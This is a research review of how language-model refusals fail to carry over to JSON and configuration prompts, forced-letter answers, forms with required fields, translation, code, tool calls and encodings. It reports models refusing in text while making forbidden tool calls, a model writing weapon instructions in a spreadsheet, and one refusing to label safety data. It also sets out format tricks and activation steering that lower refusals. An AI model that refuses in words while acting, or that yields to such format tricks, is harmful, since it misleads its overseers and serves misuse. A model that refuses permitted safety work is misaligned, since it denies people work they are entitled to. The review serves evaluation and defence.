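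Another restriction limited punctuation and word length without asking for any data format. Under it, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 22% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 69% and Claude 25%. Two of the three models gave harmful answers more often under these stylistic rules than under the JSON rule. Restrictions on the answer can therefore have a large effect without an unfamiliar data format, which makes it hard to attribute the JSON results to the format alone.

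A model may fail to refuse because the request is written in JSON or because the answer has to be, and a test that changes both at once doesn't separate these causes. A tester can separate them by comparing four conditions: prose in and prose out, JSON in and prose out, prose in and JSON out, and JSON in both directions. If the failures appear only when the answer has to be JSON, the tester can add a field for declining. Chen and colleagues' results with multiple-choice questions suggest that this could make a large difference. If the failures then disappear, that points to competing objectives. Failures that appear when the request is in JSON but the model can answer in any form are better evidence of mismatched generalization or surface cues, provided the model handles harmless JSON requests well.

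### Will more capable models fix the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix these failures. Competing objectives come from what developers reward, so a larger model trained on the same rewards has the same conflict. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Its training rewarded answers that people preferred, but it also penalized moving too far from the pretrained model and rewarded predicting ordinary text, so the method included some trade-off between safety and the habits of pretraining. Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because each new format a model can read is another that refusals must cover. They guessed that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

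Their remedy is "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it, however well the filter works in English. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the same warning about conversations in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret.

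AISI also compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on the effort developers put into them. The finding fits the claim that more capable models are not automatically safer, although the attacks were not specifically about formats.

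*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews other studies of scale, which found larger models easier to attack, harder to attack or no different, depending on the method and the models. It also reanalyses data on small text classifiers trained to withstand attacks. The computing power needed to get the attack success rate below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the size of the model, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. If refusal training behaved similarly, the computing power it needed would grow with the size of the model, but more slowly.

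Models can also appear safer for reasons other than greater caution. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. Larger models produced more safe plans, mainly because more of their plans worked. As size increased, a measure of safety awareness improved only 17% as fast as planning ability. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that among models that reason before answering, larger ones were generally safer, but further growth could reduce safety by making them too eager to help, as one would expect from competing objectives.

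Reasoning models have changed the argument most. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a sample from o1 shows the model decoding a harmful ROT13 request, comparing it with OpenAI's policy and refusing. Wei and colleagues correctly expected later models to read ROT13, but in this example the model used the same ability to refuse the request as to read it. Besides any gains from scale, OpenAI had taught o1 the text of its safety policies and trained it to reason about them. The example therefore supports Wei and colleagues' call for parity between safety and capability more than it contradicts their warning that scale alone would not solve the problem. It is also a single example that OpenAI chose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* points out that the attacks in OpenAI's wider tests predate models that reason about policy in this way, so the results are weaker evidence about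 attacks designed for such models.

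## Do models refuse harmful requests written as JSON, configuration files, tables or markup?

Small open models refuse harmful requests written in JSON or configuration formats less often than those written in prose, even when the words are the same. The evidence for this comes mainly from one April 2026 study, *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models*. Researchers know more about the effect of restricting the model's answer, which can almost eliminate refusals in some models.

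### The same words in prose and in data formats

The April study gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct malicious requests in prose and the same requests in five structured formats. The model refused substantially less often than in prose when the requests were in JSON, YAML, TOML or S-expressions (the nested parentheses of the programming language Lisp), but not when they were in XML.

Because the wording matched, the simplest surface-cue explanation, that Llama's refusals depend on single words, doesn't fit. They could still depend on longer patterns, which a data format can break up by splitting a sentence like "write me a fake doctor's note" into separate fields.

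Structure alone can't explain the XML result, because XML is as structured as JSON. Perhaps Llama's safety training included more XML, but outsiders can't check that. Exposure to a format in post-training also doesn't predict the pattern very well. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON or XML made answers to harmless questions less varied, while asking for YAML or CSV had no significant effect. It attributes this mostly to training on tool use, which relies on JSON and XML. If the same training determined refusals, Llama's refusals of JSON requests should resemble its refusals of XML requests, but they resemble those for YAML and TOML. The comparison is loose because that paper changed the format of the answer, while the Llama result comes from changing the format of the request.

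The April study also examined Llama's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Prompts in the configuration formats had similar activations, which gave the researchers a direction that separates them from prose:

configuration direction = average activation for configuration prompts − average activation for prose prompts

Adding this direction to the model's activations made it refuse less, and adding more of it reduced refusals further. The direction was nearly at right angles to the usual refusal directions. These results suggest that a configuration format does more than make a harmful request look harmless to the model. The evidence is not conclusive, because pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can disrupt a model's behaviour.

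The researchers found the same effect in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Medium 4K Instruct. All three models date from 2024 and are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, despite the word "frontier" in the paper's title. The replications used the same evaluation pipeline, so an error in it could affect every result. The pipeline included Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier that agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time when Chu and colleagues tested it on other answers. If it makes more mistakes on structured text, the measured gap is wrong by an unknown amount. An independent test on larger, current models would be more informative than further work on these three. Jailbreak researchers also use structured inputs and constrained outputs, but they often change the wording at the same time, so their success rates do not measure the effect of format alone.

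*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) provides separate evidence that training can tie a behaviour to the format of the training data. After further training on school mathematics problems, Llama 2-Chat became less safe when tested with the same prompt template (the fixed text around each question) used in that training. With a different template, it was often safer than with the training template, while still better at mathematics than before the extra training. Leaving a safety reminder out of the training template and including it in testing worked especially well, so the reminder itself probably accounts for some of the benefit. The experiment concerns a loss of refusals, but training meant to strengthen refusals could also work mainly in the template it used.

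### Tables, CSV, HTML, LaTeX and Markdown

A brief search found no study that compares refusals of the same harmful requests in prose and in tables, CSV, HTML, LaTeX or Markdown. The available evidence is about how well models understand these formats. *LTEM* (2026), which proposes a new way to write tables for language models, includes a test with harmless questions about tables in several formats. Accuracy was 81% for CSV, HTML and Markdown and 78% for LaTeX, which also led to more invalid answers.

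These scores suggest that models understand these formats well enough that, if refusals do weaken there, users could get usable help instead of the nonsense that GPT-3.5 Turbo produced in Base64. But the test asked questions about data in a table. When the table is itself the request, as with the forged doctor's note, a model has to infer the request from the headings and cells. The closest task in the test is probably looking up a value, where accuracy was 79% to 84%. On questions that required combining values, it was only 51% to 53%.

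The JSON result may not hold for all of these formats. HTML uses tags much as XML does, so models might refuse more reliably there than in JSON. The same might be true of Markdown, which is common in ordinary chats and probably appears in some safety examples. There is no similar reason to expect this of CSV. A developer could test these guesses with little work by reformatting an existing set of harmful prompts and adding harmless ones in the same formats.

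### When the answer must be a single letter

The required form of the answer can affect whether a model refuses, even when the question is in plain English. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both in their original form, with an instruction to output only a letter, and as open questions without the options. About 23% of the questions had to be reworded to make sense without the options.

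Llama refused to answer the open questions about 10% of the time, and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused in the multiple-choice version, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open attempts. Llama chose the right letter for those questions about as often as for the ones it had never refused, so it had the knowledge that it declined to give in the open version.

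Further tests showed that the instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop in refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers. With just the question and the options, this probability was about 0.5. When they added a sentence introducing the item as multiple choice, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. When they also added an instruction to reply with only a letter, it fell to about 0.05. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

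Llama can read the question and often refuses to answer it, until the prompt tells it to reply in a format that excludes refusing. A normal refusal would break that instruction, so the result fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization. Format instructions can also reduce the quality of answers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that open models reason and write worse when they have to answer in JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the instruction rather than from software that forces the model to follow the format.

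However, refusal does not seem to build up inside Llama and then lose to the instruction. Epifantsev and colleagues estimated which token the model favoured at each of its layers. With open questions that it tended to refuse, the first word of a refusal became steadily more likely from about layer 11. In multiple choice, Llama settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. The researchers also compared the activations with a refusal direction, which they calculated from other prompts:

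refusal direction = average activation for refused prompts − average activation for prompts that were not refused

On this measure, where 1 means perfect alignment with the refusal direction, the questions Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 when they were open-ended. They scored about 0.035 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

The researchers tested whether choosing a letter was suppressing refusal by disabling the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the choice. The probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This is causal evidence, but the effect is small and did not appear in Qwen.

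A letter chosen from four options gives little help to someone who wants to cause harm, so the finding matters more for interpreting benchmarks. A WMDP score measures what a model knows, and a model with a high score may still refuse the same questions in conversation. The format has a smaller effect on less dangerous topics. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on 60 questions about social bias, in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple choice and 99.2% in open form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a fixed key scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones.

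Harmful answer options can also make models more likely to give harmful detail. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of English answers with concrete harmful detail averaged 5.0% for open questions and 51.7% when the model had to choose from harmful options and explain the one it chose. When the researchers kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless, the rate fell to 2% or less in the four models they tested, although those models usually still chose an option.

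### Forms with no field for declining

When a program accepts only a completed form, a model has no accepted way to decline, much as in an exam that accepts only a letter. The most detailed evidence concerns honesty rather than harm. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social media post with a count of its replies but none of their text, and asked how people had reacted. The only honest answer was that the post did not contain this information. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

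| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required fields |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was honest whenever it had a way to decline, so it shows the effect of the form most clearly. Llama invented answers in prose as well, so the form could make little difference. Haiku, by contrast, ignored the strict form's JSON requirement in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A restrictive format can therefore make a model decline more often, although a program that expects JSON will treat such a reply as an error. In another of Usman's tests, Opus avoided this problem by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a field for the reason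 it could not answer.

Adding a way to decline works for some models but not others. All nine of the open models Usman tested still invented answers at least 60% of the time when "insufficient evidence" was an option. Chen and colleagues also found differences between models when the requests were harmful. Adding the option "I refuse to answer" cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate only fell from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose the new option just 2% of the time. Developers who use small models therefore need to test whether the model will use a refusal field before relying on it.

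Written instructions may not help either. Usman told six models not to guess at people's reactions. When the models answered in prose, this cut invented answers from 39% to 4%, but when they had to fill in required fields, it made no difference for four of the six. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so the exact rates are uncertain. A company could still write a safety rule that works when tested in chat but loses its effect after a switch to JSON output. Tool calls often use JSON too, and they can result in an action instead of a completed form.

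### Harmful material inside a document

Companies also use models to process documents, where the harm may be in the supplied text rather than the request. Chu and colleagues tested this by giving models nine ordinary tasks to perform on each of 1,357 harmful texts, which produced 12,213 answers per model. The table shows how often each task led to harmful output, averaged over nine models.

| Task | Harmful outputs |
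|---|---:|
| Translate the text | 51.2% |
| Summarize it | 40.0% |
| Explain it | 35.2% |
| Write a story from it | 32.5% |
| Polish it | 31.9% |
| Extend it | 26.8% |
| Prepare it for distribution | 14.5% |
| Write something new in its style | 9.5% |
| Write something new on its topic | 7.1% |

The rates were highest for translation and summarization, which mostly repeat what the user supplied, and lowest for tasks that called for new material. Chu and colleagues tested this more directly in a follow-up with 94 hateful texts. They asked the models for posts about a fictional character, and told them either to use only the supplied text or to add their own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful output 32 percentage points more often when told to use only the supplied text. Its refusals seem to depend partly on whether the harmful content would come from the model or the user.

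Newer models were not always safer. For each text, Llama 3 produced harmful output in an average of 0.2 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.7 for Llama 2. Among OpenAI's models, the average fell from 4.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.9 for GPT-4 Turbo, then rose to 3.2 for GPT-5.2.

Chu and colleagues suspect that safety data contains few examples of this kind. They read 500 entries from a large public set of preference comparisons and found none that resembled translation. Such examples could still make up as much as about 0.6% of the set, and developers of the tested models may have used other data. If Chu and colleagues are right, this would be a case of mismatched generalization across tasks, since the requests themselves were in ordinary prose.

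The models could often recognize the harm when prompted to look for it. Chu and colleagues asked six models to check the 94 hateful texts for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. But a user who asks for a safety check also makes clear that harmful text is unwelcome, which gives the models another reason to refuse.

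### Should a model refuse to translate or summarize harmful text?

These rates measure failure only if the models should have refused. An OpenAI moderation classifier labeled answers as harmful based only on their text, regardless of why someone might want them. The same classifier had selected the harmful texts, so it will often flag a faithful translation of one too. The translation figures therefore largely measure how often a model translated the text.

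There are good reasons to refuse some of these jobs. Translation can give dangerous instructions to people who couldn't read the original, and polishing can make propaganda more persuasive. Human translators can also face legal consequences. Chu and colleagues cite Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of supporting Al Qaeda through activities that included translating its material into English.

But many people have legitimate reasons to process harmful text. Moderators need to understand threats in languages they don't speak, and the target of a threat may need a translation for the police. The texts in the experiment included statements of intent to self-harm, which a relative or counsellor might urgently need to understand. On average, the models produced harmful output in about three of the nine tasks for each of these texts, and every such output counted as a failure.

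Refusals can also obstruct safety work. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), researchers asked a language model to label 200 examples of safety data in a fixed structure. It labelled 192 but responded to the other eight with a refusal or a message of support. All eight were among the 22 examples that concerned harmful self-harm content. The model labelled 19 other self-harm examples that were likely to provoke over-refusal. It did distinguish the more harmful material, but that didn't justify refusing to label it.

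Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal was not a problem in their tests because the texts were so severe. But a moderator may need a translation of a threat precisely because it is severe. A better criterion is what the output would enable someone to do. Translating working instructions for a weapon could give a new reader a dangerous ability, while translating a threat mostly lets its target understand what someone said.

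A model asked to summarize a harmful document can compromise by describing what it is about and omitting the steps. The scoring scheme that Yuan and colleagues describe, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, could reward such a summary more than a bare refusal. Compromise is harder in translation because omissions make the result inaccurate, and a model that leaves something out should tell the user. To test whether models make these distinctions, testers would need to give them the same text with different stated purposes, such as moderation and distribution, and separate instructions from threats and personal statements.

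## Do refusals carry over to code and tool calls?

Refusals often don't carry over to tool calls. In recent tests, models made forbidden calls for requests they had refused in chat, and sometimes refused in words while making the call. The evidence on code is more mixed. Older models seldom refused to finish or translate malicious programs, but some coding agents refused risky operations more often when they were written as code than when they were described in words.

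### What changes when a request is code

A programmer could request the forged doctor's note through code instead of asking a question. They might start a function (a named block of code), describe the note in its docstring (the text explaining what the function does), and let the model write the rest.

The 2024 paper *CodeAttack* warned early on that safety training in ordinary language may not cover requests presented as code. The natural reply to such a request is more code, so a refusal looks out of place, although a chat assistant can still decline in ordinary text. Pretraining also trained the model to continue programs. Comments tend to describe an operation in technical terms, without the alarming words that trigger some refusals. If the harm lies in the surrounding code, the model has to work out what the program does before it can refuse.

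### Finishing and translating malicious programs

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RMCBench*, measured how often 11 models released between 2022 and 2024 refused two kinds of request for malicious code. Some prompts described a malicious program in words. Others supplied malicious code from GitHub and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language. On average, the models refused 40.4% of the descriptions and 11.5% of the prompts that contained code. The table breaks these rates down but leaves out 100 descriptions with added jailbreak text.

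| Request | Average of 11 models | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Description with words such as "virus" or "attack" | 60.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Description without such words | 28.4% | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| Complete malicious code | 15.4% | 13.0% | 35.0% |
| Translate malicious code | 7.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% |

The average refusal rate drops most between two kinds of plain-English description. This fits the surface-cue explanation better than the idea that code itself is the problem. Llama-3-8B even refused to complete malicious code more often than it refused descriptions without alarming words.

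The tasks also differ in how much help they require. In most of the completion prompts, the missing part averaged under four lines, so the user already had nearly the whole program. Chu and colleagues found similar leniency with prose, as models produced harmful output most often when translating text the user had supplied. The low refusal rates for code may therefore be due more to the task than to the format. A cleaner test would describe the same program in a chat message and in the comments of an otherwise empty file.

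GPT-4 labelled the answers. In a check of 269 of them, it found all 60 refusals that people had identified, but it labelled 27 of the 38 unclear answers as harmful. The refusal rates are therefore fairly reliable, but some answers counted as compliance were useless fragments of code.

In some tests, though, coding agents, which run code as well as write it, refused unsafe requests more often in code than in text. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), agents refused 44.4% of direct unsafe requests in the code set and 28.0% in the text set. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, RedCode, in which agents rejected risky operations more often as code than as plain text. Perhaps code makes it clearer what will happen, such as which files a command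 will delete, while a description leaves room for a harmless reading. The code and text sets may also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that code makes models more likely to refuse, but they are evidence against a general rule that it makes them less likely to.

### Asking for a program instead of an explanation

Users can also ask for code as the answer, such as a working keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) instead of an explanation of how one works. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models, which refused nearly all the harmful requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If refusals should track harm, the models should have refused the code requests more often, because a working program is ready to use. Safety data may contain more harmful questions than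 harmful programming tasks. Until the tests are public, nobody else can check how closely the two sets of requests match.

Many benchmarks mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) used five language models to sort 6,675 prompts from eight benchmarks, and found 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. A model could therefore get different refusal rates on two benchmarks just because the mix differs. The total also includes 1,377 prompts, all from one benchmark, that never state a harmful purpose. A model that answers one of these has not necessarily failed to apply its refusal training. Few of the prompts test code as input, since Young and Moody classify seven of the eight benchmarks as requests in words for a program, although one of the seven, RMCBench, does include some code.

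### Current coding models

Newer models refuse malicious coding requests much more often than the models in RMCBench, at least in their developers' tests. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing), Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of 150 malicious requests when it had coding tools. On another set of 49 requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, it refused 83.2% of the time over ten runs each, so the measured refusal rate depends on the test.

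Anthropic raised the second figure to 99.6% by adding instructions to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious. The model's success rate on permitted security work also rose, from 91.8% to 95.6%, so the extra refusals did not come from general caution.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in an updated Claude Code test and succeeded on 98.4% of permitted ones. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but over-refused more. None of these tests includes the same requests in ordinary chat, so they don't show whether refusal rates differ between Claude Code and chat.

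### Refusing in words while making the call

A model with access to tools can reply in text, call a tool, or do both. If a user asks an office assistant to email a forged doctor's note, the assistant could write that it can't help with forgery and still call the email tool. A tester who read only the text would record a refusal and miss the tool call.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models for this contradiction in February 2026. They simulated workplaces in six fields, including finance, law and education, with tools that gave access to invented private data. Most of the harmful requests used known jailbreak techniques, but two of the seven scenarios in each field did not. They used fixed rules to check every call for forbidden actions, and scored the model's final message by searching for refusal phrases. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including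 3,887 with legitimate requests.

Each request ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety prompt added an instruction to check that a request was authorized before calling a tool, and the third prompt encouraged the model to call tools freely. The table shows how often each model avoided forbidden calls on the harmful requests. The last column shows how often, under the safety prompt, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message.

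| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety | No forbidden call, tools encouraged | Refused in text but made the call, safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

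The last column adds up to 219 cases, about 5% of the harmful runs with safety instructions. Nearly half came from law, where requests often mention privilege and confidentiality. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that this language reliably triggers a refusal in words without stopping the tool call.

The 5% rate counts only runs that ended in a refusal. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it had made a forbidden call. The same figure for Claude was 7%. A company that monitors only GPT-5.2's text would miss most of these calls. In other runs, GPT-5.2 masked private details in its text but included the real values in its tool calls.

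Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they look. The calls came before the final message, so a model could have requested the data and then declined to show it because it turned out to be sensitive. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the call itself is the violation, because a real system would already have received the request. That is a good reason to count the call as unsafe, but requesting data and later declining to show it is different from refusing and acting at the same time.

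The clearest examples of the second kind come from the study by Gupta and colleagues. In one, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's full record without a proper access request, but the same reply contained a tool call requesting the record, including protected health information.

By contrast, a keyword search classified 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where its reasoning acknowledged a risk before it went ahead. In one run, Claude identified an attempt at manipulation in its reasoning and ruled out bypassing security. It then requested four stored passwords and access keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The keyword method is rough, but this run shows that a model can recognize a suspicious request and still act on it.

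Software that blocked forbidden calls stopped much of the private data from reaching the user. It didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted the calls, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

### Is avoiding tools the same as refusing?

With the neutral system prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the harmful runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe, avoiding forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of them. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from choosing safer calls.

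This conclusion is too strong. When someone asks for data they shouldn't have, a successful refusal means making no call. Looking only at runs with a call excludes these refusals, so a model that refuses well seems no better than the others. Comparing tool use on harmful and harmless requests separates refusal from a general reluctance to use tools, as with refusal selectivity in text.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls, but its calls of all kinds also fell, from an average of 3.4 per run to 1.8. The drop in forbidden calls therefore may not show greater safety. The reason for the overall drop is unknown.

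### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* takes its text and action scores from the same run, so it doesn't measure whether a model would have refused the request in a chat without tools. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. They wrote the prompts in matched groups of three, with one for a chat without tools, one for a chat with tools, and one for a chat with tools and added pressure to comply. Each model received 384 harmful groups.

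Each field had five tools, and each tool had a rule defining a forbidden action, for 20 rules in all. A rule might flag a request for protected health data or a missing approval. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of each model's harmless runs, so false alarms can't explain most of the results. A Claude model judged whether the chat answers were refusals.

Conditioned divergence is the share of requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call when tools were available. It ranged from 10% to 52% under ordinary prompting. The last three columns show how it varied with the system prompt.

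| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, overall | Neutral | Safety | Tools encouraged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Chat refusals are therefore a poor guide to what these models do with tools. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since a 7-billion-parameter model had the smallest divergence.

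Safety instructions narrowed the gap in every model and nearly closed it in Gemma and Command R. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled divergence in Mistral and Command R but slightly lowered it in the other three. Adding pressure to the request raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other models. The gap therefore exists even without any special effort to get around refusals.

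Command R's low score comes partly from using tools less overall. But it also used them less often when a request was harmful, calling a tool for 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. Every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

Divergence can also understate the problem because it counts only forbidden tool calls. If a model refuses a request in chat but gives harmful help in its text reply when it has tools, the score does not increase.

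### What happens inside the models

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls by partly separate processes, and that safety training mostly shaped the process for text. Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence inside their five models, calculating a refusal direction for each by comparing harmful with harmless chat prompts.

They then measured how strongly each prompt activated this direction just before the model began its reply. This strength, the refusal signal, was lower on average with tools than without them in every model except Llama. It also helped predict behaviour. In randomly chosen pairs of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

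The researchers tested whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls by restoring it. They recorded the signal from the chat version of a request, then ran the version with tools and replaced its signal with the recorded one. The table shows what happened to calls that had been unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | By making no call | By making a safe call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
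| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Four of the five models still made most of their unsafe calls after the signal was restored. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. Gemma is the exception, but it originally made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts, so its 90% figure is based on about 40 cases.

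Making no tool call is the right outcome for many harmful requests, although Gupta and colleagues treat the lack of safer calls as a weakness of the method. The more serious problem is that strengthening the signal for all requests also reduced harmless tool use. In Qwen, the strongest change that still left its output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. A smaller change worked better in Mistral, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% with no loss of harmless tool use. No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without a major drawback.

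The direction may also not represent refusal equally well in each model. Removing it made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. In every model except Command R, removing it also changed answers to harmless prompts more than the usual standard for such experiments allows, so the restoration results could come partly from disrupting the model more generally. Llama's results are even harder to interpret because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in the main experiment but between 45% and 61% in the internal ones, and this difference is unexplained.

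The evidence for separate processes is also mixed. When the researchers recalculated the direction from prompts with tools, it was similar to the chat direction in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. These models seem to use much the same signal in both settings, but more weakly with tools. In Command R and Llama, the two directions differed considerably, which better fits the idea of separate processes.

### How much of the gap comes from the format?

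In both studies, the models could always decline in ordinary text, so the failures can't be due to having no permitted way to refuse, as they can with a multiple-choice question or a form with required fields. Mismatched generalization is a plausible cause, since the refusals that Ettinger and colleagues describe in Olmo 3's tool-use data concern missing information or tools, not harm. Competing objectives are also plausible, because even Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral system prompt told models to use the tools. Changing those instructions changed GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls by 57 percentage points.

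The wording of the prompts may also be a cause, because only the tool versions of the prompts by Gupta and colleagues name specific tools. Naming a tool directly tells the model to act, which might weaken a refusal even if the format did not.

Half of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts named the tools, and half described only the goal. The difference between the two was significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 points, and even there its direction varied by field. Naming a tool is therefore unlikely to explain most of the forbidden calls in those models. But all their runs included tools, so the comparison can't measure the effect of having tools available.

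Some chat refusals may also be due to a lack of tools rather than to safety training. One of Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts asks the model to fetch a student's academic history and email it, which a model without tools cannot do. Llama replied only that it couldn't fulfil the request, which could mean that it wouldn't or that it had no way to. If some refusals were due to a lack of tools, they would disappear once the model had them, and the measured divergence would be too high. Harmless prompts could be used to detect this only if they also needed a tool, and at least some do not, such as a question about asthma guidelines.

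A cleaner experiment would use one request that makes sense with or without tools. A tester could ask a model, in identical words with and without an email tool, to write an email to the user's manager containing a forged doctor's note. The model could draft the email in either case, so inability would not explain a refusal. A request to write to the manager about a genuine appointment would be the harmless control. In a third condition, the model would write the tool call as text that no program will run. If refusals fell both in this condition and with the working tool, the format of the answer would be a likely cause.

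These studies also cover few of the strongest models. Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Cartagena and Teixeira included leading commercial models, but only those available in February 2026. For newer models, the available results come from their developers. Anthropic reports that when the models could operate a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of harmful tasks and Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8%, but the company did not test the same tasks in chat.

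Anthropic found signs that Opus 4.6 refuses less reliably when it operates a desktop computer. In a small pilot, it helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, it used a spreadsheet to write instructions for making a chemical weapon. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, and Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in that setting. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own models, but the pilot didn't measure how often these failures occur, so the size of the gap in frontier models remains unknown.

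## Do refusals carry over to ciphers and text encodings?

Refusals carry over unevenly to encoded text. Some models answer encoded requests that they would refuse in plain English, while others refuse almost everything encoded, including harmless requests. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

Encodings come closest to a clean test of mismatched generalization, because they preserve a request's meaning exactly and testers can measure separately whether a model can decode them. The test is still imperfect because the prompt usually also tells the model that the text is encoded and what to do with it, and those instructions can change the model's behaviour by themselves.

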